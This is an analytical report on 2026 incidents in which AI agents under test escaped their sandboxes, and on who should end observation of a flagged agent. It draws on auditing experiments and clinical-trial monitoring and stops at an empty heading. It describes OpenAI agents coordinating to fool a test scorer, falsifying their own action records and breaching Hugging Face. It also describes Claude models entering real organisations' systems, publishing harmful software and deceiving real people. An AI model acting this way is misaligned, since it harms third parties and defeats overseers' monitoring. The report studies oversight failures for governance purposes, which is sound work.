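Hugging Face noticed first, although the exact day is uncertain. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday 16 July, placed the detection earlier that week. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, relaying the Wall Street Journal, reported that Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it. Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes the company's forensic reconstruction, which dates the agents' last recovered action to 14:14 UTC on Monday 13 July. If the attack ended then, Hugging Face detected it around Saturday 11 July, in the week before the one given in its disclosure.

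Hugging Face could defend its systems without knowing who was running the agent that attacked them, but it could not switch the agent off. It turned to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI could have switched the agents off but didn't know they were attacking anyone. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data.

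The alert two days later concerned the agents' activity inside OpenAI's own systems. While investigating it, responders found login details belonging to Hugging Face and asked the company to cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it already had. Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that this was how OpenAI realised the two companies were investigating the same incident. Neither company could have worked this out from its own records.

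According to OpenAI, late detection accounted for almost all of the nine days between the break-in and the call to Hugging Face. The ten-day figure in the Tom's Hardware headline is roughly right for that interval, but it doesn't mean OpenAI knew for ten days and said nothing.

In an earlier incident on 26 May, during unrelated research, agents used Hugging Face users' accounts, whose login details were exposed online, to create material on the platform. OpenAI has found no link between this and the July intrusion. Its internal team saw disallowed internet access at around that time, but it is unclear from the technical report whether the team knew that outsiders' accounts were involved. If the team knew, OpenAI had reason to contact Hugging Face eight weeks earlier than it did.

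OpenAI was much quicker to report a flaw in another company's software. On 6 July, a day after opening its investigation of the failed server, it told JFrog, which makes the server's software, about the flaw the agents had exploited. Software companies have an established practice for reporting such flaws. The report helped JFrog fix the software, but the agents were running again the day after the report.

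The public got the facts in stages. On 24 July, three days after OpenAI's first announcement, neither company had given the exact date of the attack, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). OpenAI's full timeline came out on 26 August, 60 days after its staff advised against stopping the test.

### From the alert to the stop

When OpenAI did stop the tests, on 19 July, responders began the shutdown 5 hours and 34 minutes after the first alert. In that time, agents read 956 secrets, such as passwords and keys, from one of OpenAI's internal stores and gained control of more of its research systems. They also completed their assigned test three minutes before the shutdown began.

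OpenAI's monitors now examine the models' written reasoning and their actions, and the most serious alerts page staff at any hour. If staff can't conclusively establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI now expects them to pause the activity. Applied to the 19 July alert, this rule would have called for a pause by 12:33, more than two hours before the agents read the secrets. It would also have reversed the 27 June advice if that alert had counted as serious, because the responders had confirmed that the activity was real.

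The rule still leaves the decision with the developer's employees, but it narrows their discretion by requiring a reason to continue instead of a reason to stop. This also protects junior employees, who would otherwise have to justify interrupting their colleagues' work. OpenAI is developing a way to end tests automatically if nobody answers a page. It also plans to specify who may pause an activity, isolate systems, have affected outsiders told about an incident and approve a restart. OpenAI still had to settle these questions in August, which suggests that it was unclear in June who had the authority to make these decisions.

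OpenAI also claims that its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in. The claim is plausible, but OpenAI is judging its own monitors in hindsight, and they were not running at the time. A page would have helped only if the person who answered it had made a different decision from the one made on 27 June.

### What independent investigators could check

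OpenAI invited METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, which works on AI safety, to study the agents' behaviour. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They examined about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. They estimated that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart communicated through the message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. These agents' main aim seemed to be to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

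The agents looked for ways to alter the records of their own actions because they wrongly believed the scorer would read them. This affects how much observers can trust such records. Wijk and colleagues found successful falsification in about 7% of the transcripts they assessed, all of it on a small scale. Hugging Face's server records, however, came from a separate source, and a match with them identified the agents.

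The investigators also found that a large share of the agents stopped early on 12 July, but couldn't determine why. Perez credits Hugging Face with stopping the intrusion, and its defences clearly mattered, but the attack may have faded partly because many of the test runs had ended.

The terms of the investigation left out the question of authority. OpenAI limited the scope to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and the researchers looked mostly at the last week of it. The scope also excluded OpenAI's own investigation, its planned remedies and any checking of the claims in its technical report. OpenAI could remove non-public information, although the researchers stated that it had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. The outside account is strong evidence about what the agents did, but it cannot be used to check why OpenAI's staff let them continue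 in June.

Wijk and colleagues took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which they valued at about $400,000. They wrote that, while drafting, they were aware a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders, and that this affected some judgement calls. They stand by their conclusions, but investigators who need a developer's invitation have a reason to avoid offending developers.

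### The three organisations that Anthropic's agents entered

Two days after OpenAI's announcement of 21 July, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, began searching the records of its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude had entered the real systems of three organisations. The earliest incidents dated from April. Anthropic calls the review proactive, and nobody forced the company to do it, but it was prompted by a competitor's disclosure of a similar failure. Late disclosure by one developer can therefore further delay detection at another.

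The tests ran in or through an environment supplied by Irregular, an outside company that builds and helps to run such evaluations. Claude was told to find hidden information on another machine and that it had no internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, it did have access. Claude therefore treated the real systems it reached as part of the exercise, at least at first.

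Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on Thursday 23 July, the day it found the first suspicious transcripts, and identified all three incidents on Friday 24 July. It notified Irregular and contacted the affected organisations on Monday 27 July, and published its account on 30 July. The two organisations it reached had noticed nothing, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third.

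The earliest incident went undetected for between 85 and 114 days, depending on when in April it happened. The delay between confirming the incidents and contacting the organisations was three days, including a weekend. This was a case of late detection, since the people running the tests didn't know about the first break-in at a real organisation and continued testing for about three months after it.

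The incidents ended in different ways. In the most serious, four runs of Claude Opus 4.7 entered one company's systems and obtained access to several hundred rows of its data. In all four, the model eventually recognised in its written reasoning that the company was real, but it never stopped for that reason. In another incident, Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software on a public registry. The software was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems before the registry's automatic defences removed it. Nobody at the registry knew that an AI agent had published it. In the remaining incident, an internal research model concluded that its target was real and ended the attack itself.

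That last result offers some hope that agents will increasingly hold back on their own. Anthropic rightly warns against drawing much from it, because the three models faced different situations and the comparison was not controlled. Mythos 5 had also considered that its target might be real and noted that publishing the software would then be wrong, but it reasoned its way back to believing that everything was simulated.

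In the Mythos 5 case, the agent at one point needed to pay for a service to continue. It tried several ways to get the money, all of which failed, and then found a free alternative. Anthropic does not mention any bank or payment company in its report, but a live alert that the agent was seeking money would have clearly warned the people running the test before the harmful software was published. Anthropic acknowledges that monitoring the logs in real time would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

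### The false murder tip in Philadelphia

At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July, another of Anthropic's models, Claude Haiku 4.5, sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. It was generating and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, including the department's page for public tips, where it posed as someone who might have information. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* quotes Anthropic's report, which says the instructions forbade Claude to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, make purchases or submit anything destructive. They didn't forbid it to submit forms.

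Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September and then stopped the automated process that had produced it, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*. Anthropic told the police on 7 October. The police met company representatives the next day and found the tip in a spam folder, as Shore News Network's *AI Is Now Reporting Fake Murders in Philadelphia* reports. The tip had never reached the investigators. The police made the case public on 9 October, shortly before Anthropic published its report.

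Anthropic took 72 days to notice the tip and another nine to tell the police, a total delay of 81 days. The Philadelphia police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". By the published dates, Anthropic could have concealed it for at most nine days, but the Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber reported that the company had done so for more than two months. Nine days was still late, and three times as long as the delay in July, even though the police were easy to identify and contact.

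Anthropic describes the real-world impact as minimal, and the spam filter supports this. But the filter was a matter of luck for Anthropic. The company's large July review began only five days after the tip and did not find the incident, because the review covered cybersecurity tests and this was a different activity. Searches prompted by one incident tend to look for similar ones.

A case involving Australia's Medicare portal had a similar total delay. It dates from 18 June, and the Australian government learned of it 84 days later, on 10 September. The two dates do not show how much of the delay came from late detection and how much from late disclosure, and the Philadelphia case is a reason not to assume that it was all one or the other.

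### Outside evaluators as watchers

Irregular, the outside evaluator in the Anthropic incidents, noticed nothing until Anthropic told it, even though the open connection was in Irregular's own environment and it had access to some of the records. Anthropic accepts that both companies could have reviewed the transcripts or network logs more thoroughly. Each may have relied on the other to check that the environment was sealed, as Aghion and Tirole's model would predict. The case is discouraging for the idea that an independent evaluator is better placed than a developer to stop a test because it doesn't sell the model. However, Irregular was also working as Anthropic's partner, so it wasn't fully independent.

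The UK AI Security Institute, a government organisation that tests advanced models, is further removed from the developers' commercial interests. It carried out 122 test runs from 25 to 28 July. TRT Haber reports that, in a test by the institute, Mythos 5 created false identities, contacted real people and tried to insert harmful code into a widely used open-source software project. The institute reportedly called it the most serious case of AI deception yet documented.

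An evaluator that sees its test reach a real person and continues in order to complete the planned number of runs is deliberately observing the agent while strangers bear the risk. TRT Haber's brief account leaves open whether runs continued after the first contact with a real person and who, if anyone, told the people concerned. Those two facts matter more here than the evaluator's independence, because even a researcher with no sales to protect has a reason to finish the experiment.

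### Pauses that developers chose

Developers have also stopped their own work when doing so set them back. The clearest example is from 23 July, when Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations, including those run with outside partners, on the same day it found transcripts suggesting that Claude might have reached the internet. It acted on suspicion and confirmed the break-ins only the next day. Anthropic describes these evaluations as a critical step in developing and releasing its models, so a long halt could delay its products. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an entry in an international database of AI incidents, adds that the incidents led to a temporary halt in training, but its summary is machine-written and deserves less weight than the company's own statement.

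OpenAI's pause affected more of its research. By 23 July, it had reported shutting down all work that used the family of research models behind the attack. On 25 July, it stopped all training and use of the main model and models derived from it. It also disabled the test in which the attack began, withdrew copies of the models from researchers and required a review before any of them could run again. The model was never meant for sale, so the immediate loss was research the company had already paid for rather than revenue.

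The shutdown was also slow. On 29 July, ten days after the responders had begun stopping the tests, OpenAI found another version of the model still in light use. It had missed this version even though a developer has more control over its own research model than an operator or a bank could have over any agent.

These decisions suggest that a developer will sometimes stop its own agent, but they are weaker evidence of what it does when the stakes are unclear and nobody outside the company is watching. OpenAI stopped training four days after announcing that its agents had attacked another company. Anthropic was less certain when it acted, but it did so two days after that announcement, which had made such failures front-page news. In June, when the signs were ambiguous and not yet public, OpenAI's staff let the test continue.

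### How the delays compare

In these cases, the first effective barrier was often a defence that protected a third party's systems. Hugging Face's security team contained the intrusion, the software registry removed the harmful package, and the police department's spam filter caught the false tip. In the ROME case, a cloud provider's firewall raised the alarm. None of these defences depended on knowing that the intruder was an AI agent, but they could only keep it out of one place or report its traffic. In each case the developer had to stop the agent, and usually did so much later.

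No case report describes a financial institution or regulator noticing the agent first or switching it off, because nearly all the cases arose in laboratories and few involved money. A bank might still have been able to notice the purchasing agent's three accounts.

The table shows how long the developer took to discover the agent's action, and how long after that discovery the agent was stopped and those affected were first contacted. OpenAI's case has two rows because its staff knew about the agents' activity inside the company long before they knew about the activity involving Hugging Face.

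| Case | Action to discovery | Discovery to stop | Discovery to telling those affected | Kind of delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME's mining | Undated; several training runs passed before the team identified the cause | Undated | The developer itself bore the main cost | Late detection |
| OpenAI's agents inside its own systems (from 26 June) | 1 day | 22 days, with a break from 5 to 7 July | No outside victim identified at first | Closest to deliberate observation, though with little sign of active watching |
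| The same agents at Hugging Face (from 11 July) | 9 days | Tests stopped the day before, because of a different alert | Same day | Late detection |
| Earliest of Anthropic's break-ins (April) | 85 to 114 days | Tests stopped the day before, on suspicion | 3 days | Late detection |
| False tip in Philadelphia (18 July) | 72 days | Same day | 9 days | Mostly late detection, then late disclosure |
| Australia's Medicare portal (18 June) | — | — | 84 days from the incident itself | Cannot be divided on these dates |

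## Experiments on conflicts of interest, and the case for an independent body

Companies' accounts of these incidents include dates but rarely motives. OpenAI, for example, did not say why its staff advised on 27 June that the test need not stop. Experiments can provide some of the missing evidence about motives, because researchers can change one group's incentives, leave another's unchanged and compare their behavior.

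### Interests that lengthen or shorten observation

Research value, revenue and reputation can each lead people to watch a flagged agent for longer than the evidence justifies. An agent that hides money from its operator is rare, and the developer's researchers may learn from it how to train safer models. That benefit is partly public, so an honest decision-maker would weigh it. But a publication or a lead over a rival laboratory benefits only the researchers and their employer, so it counts as private gain, the B in the stopping rule.

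The developer and the payment company also gain privately from waiting, since they earn fees only while the agent runs. Stopping the agent attracts attention, which can hurt reputations. A manager who halts purchasing has to explain why, and a developer that cuts off a customer's agent comes close to admitting that its model may be unsafe. Waiting postpones the embarrassment, and avoids it altogether if the flag is a false alarm.

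Concern for reputation can also cause a hasty shutdown. Suppose the head of purchasing worries that the three accounts will look terrible if anyone outside the company hears of them. The quickest remedy is to delete the agent, wipe its server and move the $40,000 back the same afternoon. This removes the immediate danger but destroys the conversation history that could have shown whether an outsider hijacked the agent.

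The evidence is now a liability to the person deciding, so V in the stopping rule is negative. If V is −$6,000 a day and B is zero, the head of purchasing stops the agent no matter how unlikely it is to be harmful. A policy that punishes only slow stops would encourage this. Requiring whoever stops an agent to save its records first would make it harder to delete them quietly, and copying the records usually takes far less time than investigating them.

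### When polluters stopped choosing their auditors

The most detailed experiment on independent checking took place in Gujarat, a state in western India. Since 1996, factories there with a high potential for pollution have had to submit a yearly audit of their emissions. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor. Even before the experiment, an auditor could lose its certification for a false report and could not audit the same factory more than three years in a row. But factories paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, less than it cost to take the readings properly, so auditors were probably skipping some readings.

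Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different arrangement. Of 473 plants in two industrial regions, they randomly moved 233 to a reformed system and left 240 under the old one. The experiment ran for two years and changed four things:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to use it.
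- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover proper measurements and a small profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced back-checks on a random 20% of readings, measuring the same pollutants at the same places, typically about ten days after the auditor.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The more accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

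Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for soot and dust in boiler smoke, but back-checks found that 59% of plants exceeded it. Some 73% of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, where they were unlikely to attract attention, compared with 19% of the back-check readings. Across all pollutants, about 29% of audit readings falsely showed a plant to be within the limit. The reform cut that share by about 80%, to roughly 5%.

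Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time were 18 percentage points less likely to report that a reading met the standard at plants assigned to them than at plants that had hired them. This makes it hard to blame the false reports on a few dishonest firms.

Pollution fell too, by 0.21 standard deviations on average (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary between plants). The drop came mainly from water pollution and from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group also inflated the estimate. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme readings, the estimated drop shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

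Only the dirtiest plants cleaned up, probably because of how the regulator enforced the limit. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where it was less than 1.5 times the limit. Accurate reports therefore changed plants' behavior mainly where the regulator was prepared to act on them.

The experiment can't show how much each of the four changes contributed, because they were introduced together. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. Even with back-checks, an auditor who hopes for repeat business has a reason to be lenient, and an assigned auditor will cut corners if the fee doesn't cover the work. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus had its own effect, but there was no randomly chosen comparison group without it.

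In a blog post, gulzar05 (2015) objects that nobody needed a long and expensive trial to learn that independent auditors outperform those chosen and paid by the firms they audit, and that the old system was so bad that the comparison was unfair. A bad starting point does make a reform look better, which is a good reason to expect smaller gains elsewhere. The objection does less to weaken the case for independent evaluation of AI, where developers also choose their evaluators. gulzar05 also credits the trial with creating the momentum to overcome resistance inside the regulator. Gujarat made random assignment of auditors part of its rules in 2015, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*.

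### Bias that people don't notice in themselves

Unlike an auditor who invents a reading, an engineer who decides after a week that a flagged agent is harmless may sincerely believe it, even if the engineer's employer profits from the agent. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) studied this less conscious kind of bias in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*.

In one experiment, 139 auditors from one of the largest US accounting firms read five invented cases in which the accounting rules had no clear answer. Half read that the company had hired them, and half that an outside investor had. Those hired by the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those hired by the investor. They also valued the company slightly more favourably, but that difference could have been chance.

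An eight-point gap in a role-playing exercise is modest evidence, and nine participants withdrew their answers. But real clients may have more influence than these imaginary ones. Nobody in the experiment could lose any business, and the consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias". The participants had recently left Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that shut down after a conviction for obstructing justice, so they had unusual reasons to be careful.

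In another experiment, Moore and colleagues put 112 people into groups of four, with a buyer, a seller and an adviser to each, and had them value a fictional company. After making a public report, each adviser gave the experimenters a private estimate and earned a bonus if it was close to the experts' valuation. The private estimates were still biased towards the adviser's own side, so the advisers seem to have believed their public reports. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, call the gradual process by which professionals become biased in this way "moral seduction".

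Private interests can therefore distort p, the estimated probability that a flagged agent will cause harm, as well as raise the level of p at which someone acts. If the manufacturer's staff should estimate p at 0.5 but sincerely estimate it at 0.3, they will keep watching, even though their own interests would have them stop at 0.40. Having someone else estimate p might correct the error, but asking the staff to be honest won't.

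### Disclosing the conflict instead of removing it

OpenAI has proposed that evaluators disclose their conflicts of interest, which is easier to arrange than independence. But according to Martin's summary of a 2002 article by Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore, they warned that disclosure could make auditors more biased, and that investors can't accurately allow for a conflict even when they know about it.

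Cain, Loewenstein and Moore tested the effect of disclosing a conflict of interest in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005). Participants estimated the value of the coins in a jar with help from an adviser who had seen it more closely. Advisers who earned more when the estimate was accurate suggested about $16 on average. Advisers who earned more when the estimate was high suggested about $20 if their incentive was secret and about $24 if it was disclosed. Estimators discounted the disclosed advice, but not by enough to offset the extra exaggeration. Their average guesses in the three groups were about $14, $17 and $18, respectively. One explanation is that advisers feel freer to exaggerate once they have given fair warning.

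Disclosure works better when people can refuse the conflict. Sah and Loewenstein (2014), in *Nothing to Declare*, found that advisers who had to disclose conflicts often chose to avoid them, so that they could report having none. Some AI evaluators already do something similar. METR's *Featured Research* page states that it accepts no compensation for its evaluations, and that developers give it access to their models and let it use them for free.

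### Commitment to an earlier decision

People may keep an agent running because they approved it. In Staw's *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976), 240 business students played a finance executive allocating research money between two divisions of a company. Students who had chosen which division got the first $10 million, and then learned that the choice had gone badly, gave that division about $13 million of the next $20 million. Students who were told that someone else had made the first choice, or whose own choice had gone well, gave the previously funded division between $8 million and $10 million.

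J. Scott Armstrong and colleagues (1993) found little sign of this effect in seven comparisons involving 365 people. But Staw, Barsade and Koput (1997) found a similar pattern in nine years of data on 132 Californian banks. The banks recognised and wrote off more bad loans after senior managers had left. This is weaker evidence than an experiment, because new managers may differ from old ones in other ways. Still, it supports the easy precaution of not letting whoever approved an agent's deployment also approve extensions of its observation.

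### Watchers who wait for one another

When several people are watching, each may expect another to act. Darley and Latané (1968) had students in New York talk over an intercom until one of the voices, actually a recording, seemed to have a seizure. Of the students who thought nobody else was listening, 85% went for help before the seizure ended, compared with 31% of those who thought four others could hear it.

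However, the person in danger may be no worse off. If five listeners each have an independent 31% chance of acting, the chance that at least one acts is 1 − 0.69⁵, or about 84%, almost the same as with a single listener. Philpot and colleagues (2020) studied security-camera footage of 219 street conflicts in Britain, the Netherlands and South Africa. At least one bystander intervened in about nine out of ten conflicts, and intervention was more likely when more people were present.

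Unlike a street fight, which everyone nearby can see, an agent's hidden account may appear in one log among thousands. The original experiment may therefore be closer to the situation of a developer, operator and payment company that each see part of the evidence and can't see whether the others have responded. Naming one person to answer each flag would address this and cost less than adding watchers.

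### Embedded evaluators since September 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer with access similar to an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same. Later that month, leaders of six companies made a voluntary promise at the White House to work with an independent auditor or evaluator, as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports.

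Anthropic's first choice was Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for the work and already runs a joint business group with Accenture. This arrangement resembles the old system in Gujarat, with an additional commercial tie. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

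The right to publish was also in dispute. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, citing people familiar with the talks, reported that as of 5 October both developers were still seeking strict control over publication, mainly to protect trade secrets. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own conclusions, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said that it was not seeking to approve whole reports and that its standard practice was to redact confidential information.

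On 15 October, Anthropic gave six METR employees laptops, office space and access broadly comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. METR can publish without prior approval, subject to limited redactions, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that METR may tell the public what kind of material Anthropic removed and whether it thinks the removal was justified. METR is the only evaluator with this much freedom. SecureBio, which does narrower reviews of biological risks, needs Anthropic's permission to publish.

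OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. Zvi's commentary *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* welcomes the agreements but argues they fall well short of Altman's pledge. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months examining whether models could secretly work against their developers. OpenAI can't remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. But Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

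METR had asked to analyse incidents inside OpenAI, but its initial assessment covers misbehaviour in a single large training run. Transluce, which will review OpenAI's tests of its models' behaviour, can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, such as the one that led the attack on Hugging Face. Zvi also notes that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices.

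### California's proposal

At a California Senate hearing in the autumn, METR staff member Rif Saurous said that auditors are under "soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with developers so that developers will keep working with them. METR takes no payment, so this pressure comes from its need for access. Central funding would not remove the pressure, but a guaranteed right of access might.

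In November 2026, a panel appointed by California's governor recommended that the state license auditors and revoke the licences of those that lack independence or expertise. It also recommended that the state consider assigning auditors to developers, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Auditors assigned by the state would not have to please a developer to get their next job. The legislature has not yet adopted either measure. The panel made a separate proposal for emergency shutdown orders.

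The panel also proposed a surcharge on the fees that AI companies pay to auditors, which implies that developers would still pay them. California would then assign auditors, as Gujarat did, but would not pay them centrally. If Duflo and colleagues are right, the state would need to set a realistic fee and check a sample of the auditors' work.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the evaluator | Who pays | What reaches the public or regulator |
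|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat's reformed audits | Random assignment | Central fund | Full report to the regulator |
| Faculty at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Terms still unsettled when Anthropic named it |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | METR, from its own funds | METR's reports, with limited redactions |
| Apollo at OpenAI | OpenAI | — | Two reports, with confidential material redacted |
| California's recommendations | Possibly the state | Developers | — |

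### Weaknesses of an independent body

An evaluator that depends on a developer's goodwill can lose its access, and the developer's employees may be afraid to help it. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had broken rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. One of the two says that former colleagues are now afraid to speak. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, that fear would limit what any evaluator could learn from interviews. Anthropic, by contrast, encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues.

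Early reviews gave outside evaluators even less independence. METR acknowledged in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* that it had not audited GPT-4 or Claude. It had worked under confidentiality agreements, with no right to tell others what it found and no formal expectation that its work would affect the models' release.

Qualified people are scarce. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", the security specialist Jacob Krell says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expects the METR team to spend most of its time keeping up with documents. Small teams can still find a lot when the task is narrow. According to METR's *Updates*, one of its employees and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks testing OpenAI's internal monitoring of agents and found several new weaknesses.

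Reuters reports that negotiators have discussed barring evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. The measure is meant to protect trade secrets, but it could make the shortage worse. Security is a legitimate worry, because an evaluator with access to several developers is an attractive target. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key to public models and later probed its systems, although it believes they reached no sensitive information.

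Independent researchers also benefit from striking findings, so an evaluator might exaggerate a danger or keep a suspicious agent running in the hope of a better paper. In 2025, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute argued that many tests for deceptive AI behaviour rested on anecdotes, lacked control conditions and led to exaggerated conclusions. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* describes a test in which Anthropic's researchers repeatedly closed off a model's other options until it attempted blackmail. The test's lead author said he wanted a demonstration "as shockingly harmful as possible". Such a test is a reasonable way to discover what a model can do, but a poor basis for estimating p for the purchasing agent.

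Finally, evaluators may lack a mandate when they need one. Sixty-five days passed between Altman's pledge and OpenAI's agreements, while the agents that attacked Hugging Face gained broad access to its systems in less than 13 hours. Even after access is agreed, a broad review takes time. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot review of agents used inside four developers, covered a period ending on 16 March and was published on 19 May. Embedded staff could respond faster, but the published terms give them only access and a right to report, not the power to stop an agent.

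### How far the pollution results carry over

The finding most likely to apply to AI is that auditors report differently when the audited firm neither chooses nor pays them. The size of that difference is much less likely to apply. Duflo and colleagues think the same conflict of interest exists in every market where firms hire their own auditors, but they caution that their findings may not apply to other sectors or to environmental regulation in other countries.

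Pollution is easier to check than an agent's intentions. Two teams can measure the same chimney ten days apart and compare the results with a legal limit. No such limit exists for an agent's suspicious behaviour, and the behaviour may not recur. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to ensure that test results are very informative about a model outside the specific settings tested. In the closest equivalent to a back-check, a second team would examine a random sample of the same saved transcripts and payment records. This would catch careless or lenient reading, but it would not recover evidence missing from the records.

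Random assignment also requires enough auditors. In its second year, the Gujarat experiment drew on 34 audit firms that could inspect a plant in about a day. Only a handful of groups can evaluate the most advanced AI systems, and each needs time to learn a developer's tools. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where auditors need time to learn a client's business. For AI, the state could assign an evaluator for a fixed term of several years, which would keep the developer from replacing it after an unwelcome report.

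Gujarat's auditors supplied readings, and a regulator with the power to cut off a plant's electricity decided what to do. The experiment therefore supports having an independent body establish the facts about a flagged agent, but it leaves open who should end the observation. The auditors also made scheduled visits three times a year, but if the purchasing agent starts moving its $40,000 tonight, someone has to limit the payments before an evaluator can examine the records.

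## Clinical trials and police operations: who ends observation while harm may continue

Gujarat's auditors measured pollution that the regulator could deal with weeks later, but clinical researchers and police officers sometimes have to keep watching while people may be getting hurt. If they stopped early, they would lose knowledge that could protect others. Their rules for ending observation come from long and sometimes disastrous experience.

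### Data monitoring committees

In a large drug trial, some patients receive the new drug and others a placebo or an existing treatment. The trial is usually blinded, so neither the patients nor their doctors know who is getting which. Each doctor sees only a few of the patients, so they could all miss a rise in deaths among those taking the drug. A data monitoring committee, a small group of outside experts, compares the treatment groups during the trial and advises whether to continue, change or stop it.

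*Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), draft guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), traces the idea of these committees to 1967. Advisers to the US National Institutes of Health recommended them that year because people closely involved in a trial could not be fully objective about its early results. The draft is not yet in effect, according to Advarra's *The Data Monitoring Committee Charter Is Now a Strategic Governance Document*. US rules require a committee only for certain emergency research without patients' consent, but the FDA strongly recommends one whenever patients risk death or serious illness.

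The sponsor, the company or institution responsible for the trial, usually appoints the committee and pays its members. Members should have no other continuing financial ties to the sponsor or its direct competitors, and the FDA advises against choosing people with strong views on the treatment. This is similar to the old arrangement in Gujarat, where factories picked and paid their own auditors. But a sponsor that can't see the early results doesn't know when to pressure the committee, whereas a factory knew when it had a bad reading to hide.

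Only the committee and the statisticians who prepare its reports should see how the groups compare. Doctors who heard that a drug seemed to be working might choose different patients for the trial, and a sponsor might change what the trial measures to suit the drug. The committee therefore discusses the comparison in closed sessions and meets the sponsor in open ones to discuss matters such as recruitment. It can then draw on the sponsor's knowledge without letting the sponsor see the results, which is one practical way to avoid choosing between an informed decider and a neutral one. The FDA warns against defining independence so strictly that it excludes the researchers who know most about the subject.

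### Limits set before the results arrive

The committee works under a written charter that sets out when members will meet, what data they will see and what would justify stopping the trial. Members should accept the charter before they see any results, and ideally before the first patient enrols.

The usual measure is a p-value, the probability that chance alone would produce a gap between the groups at least as large as the one observed. (It is unrelated to p in the stopping rule.) Suppose a drug has no effect, and the committee checks the results ten times at equal intervals. If it stops the trial whenever the p-value falls below 0.05, it will wrongly stop about 19% of such trials. A limit of 0.01 at each check reduces that to about 5%. Nobody can calculate these error rates if the committee chooses its limit after seeing the results.

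Committees usually require less proof to stop a trial for harm than to stop it for benefit. The FDA allows for exceptions, for example when a drug seems to be working and the committee needs a more precise estimate of a possible side effect to weigh against the benefit. The committee can also recommend milder steps than stopping, such as lowering the dose or pausing enrolment until an uncertainty is resolved.

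The committee only advises, and the sponsor makes the final decision. Sponsors should discuss unplanned changes to a trial with the FDA before making them, but should act as quickly as possible if participants are in imminent danger. The theory of referrals supports giving the same freedom to an operator that wants to stop an agent.

### The torcetrapib trial

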